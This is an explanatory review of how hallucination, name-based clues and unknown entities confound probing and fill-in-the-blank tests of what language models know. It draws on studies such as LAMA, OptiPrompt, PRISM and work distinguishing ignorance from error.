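# Hallucination and Unknown Entities as Confounds in Probing What Language Models Know

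## Probes, activations and entities a model never learned

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next piece of a text. Training adjusts its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until it predicts text from the web and other collections well. In the process, the parameters come to hold many facts about the world. To find out which facts, researchers can ask the model questions and mark its answers, or they can record the numbers it computes while processing a name and look for facts there. Both methods need a list of entities, which are named things such as people, cities, films and songs. Almost any long list includes unknown entities, about which the model learned nothing usable. Some are real but obscure, and others are names that researchers invented as test cases. The model still answers questions about unknown entities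 and computes numbers for them, and unless someone filters out these results, they enter the data as if they were knowledge.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with unfinished sentences. A typical model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Honolulu", and it may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". No famous person is named Brenda Johnston, and the model has no facts about her. Yet "Portland" is a city and fits the grammar, so it reads as plausibly as "Honolulu".

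### From a name to an activation

A model does not process whole words. It cuts text into tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary, and a name usually takes several: "Pietro Mennea", an Italian sprinter, becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" in an example from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers often several thousand long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The two older open models in that study, GPT-2 and GPT-J, have 48 and 28 layers. Each layer adds two updates to each token's vector:

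$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{out}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{in}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{att}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{mlp}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\text{in}}$ is the token's vector as it enters the layer and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{out}}$ is the vector as it leaves. The update $\mathbf{u}_{\text{att}}$ comes from attention, which is the only part of the network that moves information between tokens and moves it only from earlier tokens to later ones. $\mathbf{u}_{\text{mlp}}$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's vector separately. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation.

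Researchers usually read an entity's activation at the last token of its name because information only travels forwards through the text. In "Pietro Mennea", "nea" is the only token whose activation can draw on the whole name. The layer also matters, because a name is often split into several tokens. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that 97% of the places and historical figures it tested span more than one token for Pythia, a family of open models, with a median of three. Before the first layer, the vector at the last position represents only a fragment like "nea", and later layers have to combine information from the name's tokens to represent the person.

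Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used this method on a large scale. They ran 39,585 place names through Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, and saved the activation at the last token of each name in each layer. The activations from one layer form a table with one row per entity. Labeling each row, here with the place's latitude and longitude, turns the table into an activation dataset.

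### Probes and how to score them

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes a single score,

$$s = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight for each number in it, and $b$ is a constant. Training chooses the weights so that "yes" items score high and "no" items low. With more than two classes the formula becomes $W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$, the form that *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses, and the probe outputs one score per class. Latitude is a number, not a class, so Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a ridge regression:

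$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda\|W\|_2^2$$

$A$ is the table of activations and $Y$ is the true coordinates. The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second term penalises large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting noise, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The probe can still memorise. A probe on the largest Llama-2 model has 8,192 weights for each coordinate, enough to store a good deal about particular training examples. So researchers fit the probe on a training set and test it on entities it never saw. On held-out places, the probe for Llama-2-70b reached an $R^2$ of 0.91, meaning its predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the true coordinates. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a further check, devised by Hewitt and Liang, in which researchers give the items random labels and retrain the probe.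 Any accuracy it still reaches must come from memorisation.

For yes-or-no properties, the usual score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe is meant to separate names a model has learned about from names it has not. It gives three learned names scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unknown names scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The learned name scores higher in five of the six possible learned-unknown pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A probe that scores at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high value does not provide a cut-off for classifying a single name.

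A probe's score does not show whether the probe has detected the property under study or a confound, which is another property that varies with it. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. ReDeEP, a detector that reads a model's internal states to flag unsupported answers, had scored an AUROC of 0.73 for Llama-2-7B on a benchmark that mixes three tasks. They wrote a rule that ignores the answer and flags every item whose task is turning structured data into prose, and it scored 0.71. The rule works because human annotators had marked 86% of the responses in that task as hallucinated, against 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries. Within the structured-data task alone, ReDeEP scored 0.40, worse than chance. A linear probe could also identify that task's items from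 the activations without error, so the confound was available to any detector that reads them.

Belinkov also warns that the probe is trained separately from the model, and that it can read a property from an activation even if the model doesn't use that property to make predictions. Finding out whether the model uses it requires intervening in the computation and observing the output.

### Recalling a fact, and having none to recall

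For each of two models, Geva and colleagues collected about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple". They then switched off parts of the network and measured how much this impaired its predictions. Their results support a three-step account of recall, meaning the retrieval of something the model learned about a particular entity.

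1. **Early layers enrich the name.** At the last token of the name, the MLPs add information about the entity. Translated into vocabulary, GPT-2's activation for "Iron Man" yields tokens like "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 top tokens for a name also turned up in Wikipedia paragraphs about its bearer. Cancelling a run of early MLP updates cut that share by about 88%; cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%.
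2. **Middle layers carry information to the end of the prompt**, where the model computes its next token. Cutting the connection from the end of the prompt to the name, in the middle and upper layers, lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Cutting the connection to the other words ("is owned by") cost 35% to 45%, and did so at earlier layers, so the relation arrives before the entity does.
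3. **Later layers extract the attribute.** The end of the prompt now encodes what the sentence asks for, and attention pulls the matching item out of the enriched name. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, the top token in at least one attention update was already the final answer.

The division into steps is partly a matter of presentation. Geva and colleagues include only the relation in the middle step and treat the arrival of the entity's information as part of the extraction. Cheang and colleagues, summarising the same work, put the entity's information in the middle step, as above. The knockout results are consistent with both descriptions. A more serious limit is that the evidence comes only from correct answers, given by two models that are small by today's standards.

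For an unknown entity such as Brenda Johnston, the early layers have little to add, perhaps only that the name looks like an English-speaking woman's. But the end of the prompt still encodes a request for a city. After the last layer, a function called softmax converts the scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary into probabilities that sum to one. Softmax has no output for "nothing found", so some token must be the most probable, and after "was born in the city of" it will probably be the start of a common city name. The answer is a guess based on the form of the name, the wording of the prompt or general frequencies.

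The model could continue with "I don't know", but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers' own tests discourage this. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is higher than that of "I don't know", and tuning a model to do well on such tests tunes it to guess. Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

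In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. At the end of each prompt, they compared the scores of the highest-scoring token that would begin an answer and the highest-scoring token that would begin an "I don't know". On questions that had no answer, the answering token still scored higher 27% of the time on average. Components that favour answering acted in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the effect. The questions lacked a definite answer or a necessary passage of text, so the finding applies to unknown names only by analogy. The closest work on names is *Do I Know This Entity?* by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), who found internal signals of recognition that differ between entities a model has learned about and entities it has not. They located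 these signals with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, and tested them by steering, that is, adding a chosen direction to the activations.

### Rare facts and the measurement of popularity

Models seldom learn facts that appear only a few times in their training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched the training data of several models for documents that mention both the entity in a quiz question and the entity in its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. Human annotators who had the source text did best on the rare questions, which suggests that the models didn't do worse on them simply because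 they were harder. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents and was poor both times on those that had lost few.

In their counts, when a question's two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them no longer correlated with accuracy. This matters for sorting entities into known and unknown, because a model can be trained on many documents about a person without learning where she was born.

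Kalai and colleagues derive a floor for the error rate of a model fresh from this kind of training. Use the model as a judge that accepts any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability, and let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be how often this judge is wrong on an even mix of valid and false statements. The share of false statements among those the model itself generates then satisfies

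$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the ratio of possible valid statements to possible false ones, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are off. Birthdays follow no pattern, so for people missing from the data the judge does little better than a coin toss. Its error is near one half, each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one, and the floor rises towards 100% unless the model abstains. A related result covers facts that occur exactly once: if 20% of the birthdays in the training data do, one should expect false answers on at least 20% of birthday questions.

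Larger models still have this problem. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), accuracy on the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities stayed between 15% and 19% for models ranging from 6 billion parameters to GPT-3. Those models are old, but the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still describes failures on low-frequency knowledge as persistent, even as average performance has improved.

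"Least popular" in that 2022 study means fewest views of the entity's Wikipedia page. Page views are easy to look up, whereas counting names in trillions of words takes a lot of computation and is impossible for many models because the developer keeps the training data private. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) compared the two measures in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, using the OLMo models, whose full training data is available. Across 2,000 entities, page views and true counts had a Spearman correlation (the agreement between two rankings, where 1 is perfect) of 0.76, but among the rarest entities it was 0.10. The sample held only the 200 rarest and 200 most frequent entities of each type. Leaving out the middle inflates the overall correlation, while the narrow range of counts among the rarest entities lowers theirs.

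Other comparisons vary widely. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) finds a correlation of 0.81 for 525 concepts in a widely used training corpus, although it lists only 49 occurrences of "Dark Souls (video game)", which suggests a search for that exact title, brackets included. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.35 between page views and mentions in Wikipedia's own text. Counting an entity's entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, is no more reliable. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) finds that this count has a correlation of 0.29 with training-data counts (Pearson's, which compares values rather than ranks, on a log scale). Popularity distinguishes Barack Obama from Brenda Johnston, but it is a poor guide to which of two obscure people a model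 has learned about.

### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers define "hallucination" differently. Kalai and colleagues use it for a plausible falsehood, judged against the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the output with the model's training data and the prompt, and uses "factuality" for agreement with the world. In its example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics. By December 2024 this was false, because Paris had since hosted the Games, but it was not a hallucination by this definition because it was faithful to what the model had learned. A confident description of a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore is a hallucination under the same definition.

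Whether a claim about an unknown entity counts as a hallucination can depend on whether it is judged against the world or against the model's training data. If a model says that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland without having learned anything about her, the claim may happen to be true of a real person, but the model still made it up. A definition that covers both standards is that a hallucination is a fluent factual claim that is wrong or that nothing the model learned supports.

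The lucky "Portland" is the simplest case of confusing answering with knowing. Recognising can also be confused with recalling, since a model may process "Barack Obama" as a name it has learned about and still fail to retrieve the fact in question. Familiarity can be confused with truth as well. Cheang and colleagues point out that Obama's name appears near "Chicago" so often that a model may give Chicago as his birthplace, which is false even though both names are familiar to the model. They class this error as an associated hallucination.

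## Correct answers that do not show knowledge

When a model completes "Dante was born in" with "Florence", it is natural to conclude that the model knows where Dante was born. The conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The model gave the correct answer.
2. To give it, the model had to use something it had learned about Dante. The form of his name, the wording of the sentence and the frequency of "Florence" as an answer would not have been enough.
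3. The model learned the fact in its own training, and the researcher did not supply it while preparing the test.

Checking an answer against a database is easy, but it is much harder to check where the answer came from. Experiments since 2019 have found many correct answers that needed no knowledge of the entity.

### The fill-in-the-blank test

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, based a test called LAMA on this inference. They took facts from databases and wrote a sentence template by hand for each relation, with a blank for the answer, as in "Dante was born in ___". They counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled the blank correctly. The largest part of the test has 34,039 Wikidata facts across 41 relations. Every answer is a single token, and a model scores a point if it ranks the right one first among about 21,000 candidates.

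The best model they tested was BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters. BERT is a masked model, which means it predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides, whereas GPT-2 and Llama predict the next token from the text before it. BERT-large filled 32.3% of the Wikidata blanks correctly. A conventional system that extracted facts from sentences stating them reached 33.8%, with generous help in matching names.

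Petroni and colleagues called their measurement a lower bound on what a model knows. They had found that the wording of a template affects the score and that some relations have better templates than theirs. A model can fail on a badly worded template even when it has learned the fact, which makes the score too low. But the score is a lower bound only if all the errors lower it. If a model can also fill blanks correctly without having learned the facts, the score may be too high.

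Petroni and colleagues' own results gave some reason to suspect this. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%. BERT-large did better when the answer appeared often in its training data, but they found no such benefit when the entity it was asked about appeared often, which is odd if the model was recalling facts about that entity. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, its top five candidates were Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna. Florence is correct, but someone who had never heard of Conti could have produced the same list from his name. Petroni and colleagues also warned that BERT might have learned which words occur together without "understanding" the sentences.

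### Clues in names and prompts

BERT correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais. Jean is a typical French name, though, and for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, the smaller BERT-base answers Italian. It gives Albanian for Orane Demazis and English for Annick Alane, who were also French-speaking actors. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, measured how much such clues contribute by deleting the questions whose names were too helpful:

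1. They deleted every question whose answer appears inside the entity's name, such as the maker of the Apple Watch. This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.
2. For questions about a person's language, nationality, or place of birth or death, they split the name at the spaces, here into "Jean" and "Marais".
3. They had BERT complete "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", and did the same for "Marais". For other relations they replaced "language" with "city" or "country".
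4. If the correct answer was among the top three completions for either part of the name, they deleted the question.

The person-name steps removed 58% of the questions about native languages. BERT-base scored 29.2% on the original questions, 22.3% once questions whose answers were contained in names were removed, and 20.2% after both filters. BERT-large's score fell from 30.6% to 23.0%.

The remaining questions might have been harder. To check, Poerner and colleagues tested a version of BERT that replaces the name with a vector that a separate system learned from Wikipedia's text and links. This version cannot read the name's spelling, and its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2% after filtering. Most of BERT's loss therefore seems to come from losing the clues. The filtered score still doesn't count every fact BERT knows, because the filter deletes the question about Jean Marais even if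 BERT did learn his native language.

The filter also does not remove answers that are right because they are common. Zhong, Friedman and Chen found in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) that always giving the most common answer scored 23.8% on the filtered Wikidata questions, while BERT-base scored 21.8%.

The prompt can also suggest an answer. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) hid both the subject and the answer, so BERT-large had to complete "___ was born in ___". Because the sentence names nobody, the model's probabilities for the second blank can only reflect the prompt. The researchers compared these probabilities with how often BERT-large predicted each answer when the subject was visible. The correlation was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations.

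They also built a second test with the same 41 relations, in which every answer to a relation is equally common. The five most common answers cover 48% of a relation's questions on average in LAMA and 8% in the balanced test. BERT-large's predictions hardly changed. The five answers it gave most often made up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and 52% on the balanced test, but its accuracy dropped from 30.4% to 16.5%.

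Cao and colleagues call this "guided guessing", in which the prompt determines the general spread of answers and the subject has a moderate influence. The subject must have some influence, because the most common answer in the balanced test is correct for less than 2% of the questions, and BERT could not have scored 16.5% by always giving the same answer. But this influence could come from the subject's name as well as from anything BERT learned about the subject, and the comparison cannot separate the two. Some of the drop may also come from the rarer answers in the balanced test, which BERT had probably seen less often.

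### Prompts that learn the answers

If LAMA's score was a lower bound, better prompts should raise it towards the true figure. Several groups therefore searched for prompts automatically, and scores rose. Cao and colleagues examined some of the highest-scoring prompts and found that, for the relation "work location", replacing "used to work in" with "was born in" raised accuracy from 11% to 40%. The new prompt favoured places that were common answers in the test, and it can hardly have been better at retrieving workplaces, since it is about birthplaces.

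Search methods tune their prompts on other facts of the same relation, none of which appear in LAMA. Zhong and colleagues' search method, OptiPrompt, places several vectors, instead of words, next to the entity's name and adjusts them until BERT predicts the tuning facts well. This raised BERT-base's score from 31.1% with LAMA's hand-written prompts to 48.6%. They then ran controls to find out how much of this could have come from the tuning facts, even though learning that Dante was born in Florence should reveal nothing about John Donne's birthplace.

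Two simple classifiers answered some LAMA questions correctly without using a language model. One always gave the most common answer in the tuning facts and scored 17.3%. The other, a Naive Bayes classifier, learned which words in a name go with which answers and scored 24.6%. It scored 62% on manufacturers, because names like "BMW M Coupe" contain the maker. It also learned that an organisation with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA.

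As a further control, Zhong and colleagues erased everything BERT had learned by resetting its parameters to random numbers, then tuned prompts for the randomized network. OptiPrompt still drew correct answers from it. Most were the most common answer for the relation, but some were not, so the prompts had also picked up associations between names and answers. These correct answers can only come from the tuning, as in Hewitt and Liang's random-label check for probes.

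Finally, they divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. They called a fact easy if it could be predicted from the tuning facts, either by the Naive Bayes classifier or by a BERT that they had partly or wholly randomised and then trained on those facts.

| Prompts given to BERT-base | All (34,039) | Easy (10,546) | Hard (23,493) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written (LAMA) | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Mined from text and paraphrased (LPAQA) | 34.1% | 47.0% | 25.6% |
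| Searched word by word (AutoPrompt) | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| Tuned vectors (OptiPrompt) | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt gained 11 points over the hand-written prompts overall but only 2.4 on the hard facts. For the relation "position held", its prompt was a string of unrelated words that made BERT answer "bishop" every time. OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on the hard facts, so it probably does retrieve more of what BERT learned, though less than its total gain suggests. The division into easy and hard facts is approximate, because BERT may have learned some of the easy facts in its own training, and a better guesser might predict some of the hard ones.

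These objections are not specific to masked models such as BERT, which dates from 2018. Any model trained on text can learn that Jean is a French name, and the same problems turned up in models that predict the next token. The BERT scores themselves are out of date, since current models have learned far more facts and people question them in ordinary language.

### Sorting recall from guesses

Geva and colleagues based their three-step account of recall on correct completions of prompts from a collection called CounterFact. GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, completes 1,209 CounterFact prompts correctly. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) inspected these completions in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* and found 510 in which the name or the prompt hinted at the answer. Another 193 had no detectable hint but were about entities with so few Wikipedia page views that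 the model had probably not memorised the fact. Only about 478 had both many page views and no detectable hint, so these are the likely cases of recall.

Some prompts can be completed with little or no knowledge of the entity. One ends "professionally plays the sport of ice", and the answer is "hockey". In 22 cases, scrambling the entity's name made the "known" answer more probable. Eight prompts contain the word "not", so the answer marked as correct makes the sentence false.

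Saynova and colleagues developed a method called PRISM to separate such cases. It sorts prompts by whether the model's prediction completes a fact or just continues the text, whether the answer stays the same when the prompt is paraphrased, and whether the answer could come from a surface clue. Because models differ in what they have learned, each needs its own dataset, so the researchers built separate ones for GPT-2 XL and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

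| Scenario | How PRISM selects it | Example from GPT-2 XL | Samples: GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | A Wikipedia sentence, cut off before an ordinary word | "Nara also enjoyed success in": "the" | 1,000; 1,000; 1,000 |
| Guesswork | A real entity with few page views; the answer is in the top three for only one paraphrase | "Joseph Clay was originally from": "Ohio" | 3,282; 2,917; 2,822 |
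| Heuristics recall | A fabricated entity; the answer is in the top three for at least five paraphrases, with one type of clue | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of": "Ukraine" | 8,352; 8,414; 9,224 |
| Exact fact recall | A real entity with many page views; the correct answer is in the top three for at least five paraphrases, with no clue found | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": "Singapore" | 1,322; 5,481; 5,995 |

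The three fact-completing scenarios use seven relations, such as birthplace and citizenship. A popularity score of 1,000, calculated from Wikipedia's 2019 figures, separates few page views from many. PRISM looks for three types of clue. The simplest is an answer that overlaps with the name. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell". To detect a clue in a person's name, the researchers ask the model which country or city the name is common in, much as Poerner and colleagues did. To detect a clue in the prompt, they replace the entity with "he", "she" or "it". In both these checks, a clue counts if the original answer is among the model's top ten.

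Neither guesswork nor heuristics recall uses facts learned about the entity, but heuristics recall gives more consistent answers. Researchers often treat an answer that stays the same when the question is paraphrased as confident, and a confident answer as a sign of knowledge. Yet GPT-2 XL gave thousands of consistent answers about invented people, towns and bands whose names came from an online generator. Consistency can show that an answer has a stable basis, but that basis may be only how the name sounds.

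PRISM's filters also miss some clues. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 consistent answers about fabricated entities that none of the filters could explain. For example, it associated "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. Saynova and colleagues dropped these answers from the dataset, but similar guesses about real people could pass as exact recall if they happened to be correct. Requiring many page views makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

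### Which layers matter

With the prompts sorted, Saynova and colleagues repeated two well-known experiments. The first, causal tracing, measures how much each part of the network contributes to an answer. The researcher runs the prompt normally and records the answer's probability, then adds noise to the vectors for the entity's name, which usually lowers it. A third run keeps the noise but restores one internal state to its normal value. The effect of that state is the share of the lost probability that returns:

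$$\text{effect} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noised}}}{|P_{\text{normal}} - P_{\text{noised}}|}$$

If noise cuts the probability from 0.6 to 0.1 and restoring one state raises it to 0.4, the effect is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Meng and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2022, found the largest effects in the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the name. They took this as evidence that those MLPs retrieve stored facts.

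In PRISM's data for GPT-2 XL, only exact fact recall has a clear peak there. For guesswork and generic language modelling, the decisive states are in late layers at the last token of the prompt. For heuristics recall, no position stands out. Results for the two Llama 2 models were broadly similar.

Saynova and colleagues then mixed the three fact-completing scenarios in roughly equal parts, and the peak reappeared in the average. Two thirds of the mixture came from scenarios without such a peak, so anyone who saw only the average would have been wrong about most of the prompts. The peak is clearest in exact recall, which supports Meng and colleagues' idea that these MLPs retrieve facts, but the idea does not extend to every correct completion.

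The other experiment was attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues had used to cut the connection between the end of the prompt and other tokens. The table gives the approximate maximum drop in the answer's probability for GPT-2 XL, with their earlier figures in the last row.

| Prompts | Entity's name cut off | Other words cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
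| Heuristics recall | little or none | 20% |
| Generic language modelling | 7% | 50% |
| Correct completions, unsorted | 60% | 35% to 45% |

Exact recall depends more on the name and less on the other words than the unsorted figures suggested. Saynova and colleagues think the earlier experiment averaged recall and guesswork together, and the numbers fit that explanation. The results for heuristics recall are harder to understand. Cutting off the name makes the answer more probable when the clue is in the prompt, as one would expect, but lowers the probability only slightly when the clue is in the name. If GPT-2 XL predicts that "Hirashima Hideyoshi" is a citizen of Japan because the name sounds Japanese, the probability should fall much more. Saynova and colleagues do not explain why it doesn't.

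They also trained a small neural network to identify the scenario from causal-tracing results alone. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, where chance would give 25%. The network may have learned to detect guesses from inside a model, but it may instead have learned other differences between the scenarios. Only heuristics recall uses fabricated names, and only exact recall requires the answer to be correct. The tracing results also varied with the probability of the answer. Even within a scenario, less probable answers depended more on the last token of the prompt.

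### Why some relations draw more invented answers

PRISM's models always produce an answer. Instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests, can decline, and do so more often for some relations than others. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* that this difference depends on how models represent each relation.

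The 3,000 questions about fabricated entities cover 15 relations, with 200 questions for each. One asks which country Tedoso Hall is in, and another asks who the CEO of Dalete Systems is. Any specific answer counted as a hallucination, even if it was hedged or might be right by accident, and the only other category was a refusal. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, sorted the answers, and its labels matched those of human checkers on all 200 answers in a random sample. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible real matches for only five questions. But such a search cannot show that a name never occurred in the training data, and some of the invented people had ordinary names.

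To measure linearity, Lu and colleagues used real facts. For each fact, they took a middle-layer vector $\mathbf{s}$ for the subject, such as a landmark, and a late-layer vector $\mathbf{o}$ for the answer, such as its country. On three quarters of the facts in a relation, they fitted one formula to convert subjects into answers:

$$\hat{\mathbf{o}} = W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

They fitted it by ridge regression, the method Gurnee and Tegmark used for coordinates. On the remaining facts, they measured how much closer the formula brought the subject's vector to the direction of the correct answer:

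$$\Delta\cos = \text{mean}\left[\cos(\hat{\mathbf{o}}, \mathbf{o}) - \cos(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{o})\right]$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In one set of examples, the cosine score was 0.94 for the country of a landmark and 0.62 for the CEO of a company, so a single formula works well for countries and less well for CEOs.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can apply something like this formula to any name. For a highly linear relation, even an unknown name then ends up in the region where the possible answers lie, and the model has a plausible country to offer. For a less linear relation there is no such shortcut, so the model is more likely to decline. The prediction is that linear relations will draw more hallucinations, and across the 15 relations they did in all four models:

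| Model | Correlation of linearity with hallucination rate | Rate: "single short phrase" instruction | Rate: no instruction | Rate: answer only if you know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.66 | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.58 | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.84 | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.60 | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |

The correlations come from the main experiment, in which Lu and colleagues told the models to answer with a single short phrase. Without that instruction, the correlation held for every model except Llama, which almost never answered. When the models were told to answer only if they knew, hallucinations nearly disappeared, so there was almost nothing to correlate. Linearity may help explain which relations are most prone to hallucination, but the instruction affects how often a model invents an answer far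 more.

With only fifteen relations, Lu and colleagues checked whether a single one drove the result. Every correlation stayed above 0.5 when they left out each relation in turn. The correlation also persisted after controlling for question length and how realistic the invented names looked. Two larger models from Mistral, with 24 and 123 billion parameters, gave correlations of 0.90 and 0.58.

A simpler explanation is that linear relations have fewer possible answers. There are far fewer continents than company bosses, and a small set of answers is easier both to fit with a formula and to guess from. Lu and colleagues controlled for this in six ways, using the answers in the real facts. Linearity still made a statistically significant contribution in five of them, but not in the sixth ($p = 0.088$), which used the effective number of answers (a count that gives less weight to rare ones).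 That count is a natural measure of how easy an answer is to guess, so the simpler explanation remains a serious alternative. Lu and colleagues fitted their formula only to real entities and did not test whether it predicts the models' answers for invented names. They say their results do not establish a cause.

Whichever explanation is right, a correct answer is better evidence of knowledge for some relations than for others. On real entities, when the models answered, they were more accurate on the more linear relations, and even their wrong answers were more often of the right type. A model that has learned nothing about an obscure landmark may still answer "United States", as one did for Tedoso Hall, and for a real landmark that guess will sometimes be correct. An invented CEO name, such as "Golan Vekstein" for Dalete Systems, is almost never right.

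## Wrong answers that do not show ignorance

A model can learn a fact and still fail to produce it, though researchers often take a wrong answer as evidence that the model never learned the fact. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, correctly gives "pentahedron" as the term for a solid with five flat faces when three solved examples precede the question. When the prompt opens with an instruction to be accurate and a single example, it gives "pentagon". Anyone who tried only the second prompt would have concluded that the model did not know the term.

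### Ignorance and error

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, report this example and divide wrong answers into two types. In an HK- error, the model does not hold the correct answer in its parameters. In an HK+ error, it holds the answer but gives a wrong one. Nobody can look a fact up in the parameters, so they infer the type from the model's answers:

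1. They put three solved examples before the question and collect six answers. One is the greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step. The other five are samples, in which the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At 1 the probabilities apply unchanged, and lower values favour the likeliest tokens. Simhi and colleagues use 0.5.
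2. If none of the six answers is correct, they label the question HK-. If all six are correct, they count the fact as known. They leave out mixed results, which made up about 5% of questions in a trial.
3. They ask the known questions again with a different prompt. A wrong answer is now an HK+ error.

They tried four such prompts. The mildest tells the model to be factual. Another has a character, such as a nervous grandmother, ask for help with hard questions. A third contains typos and casts the model as Bob, a weak student who only needs to pass a test. The strongest opens with three examples with wrong answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France. For two collections of general-knowledge questions, the table shows how many of the known ones each model then got wrong.

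| Model | Questions | Be factual | Character | Weak student | Wrong examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 4.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Natural Questions | 8.2% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 5.3% | 4.9% | 6.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 11.9% | 12.6% | 13.9% | 15.7% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | TriviaQA | 4.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 18.3% |
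| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Natural Questions | 9.7% | 12.5% | 12.3% | 21.8% |

These are shares of the known questions only. Of all the errors that Simhi and colleagues labelled, HK+ errors made up 5% to 11% with the character prompt and 7% to 27% with the wrong examples. So if the HK- labels are right, a wrong answer on these questions was still more likely to be HK- than HK+.

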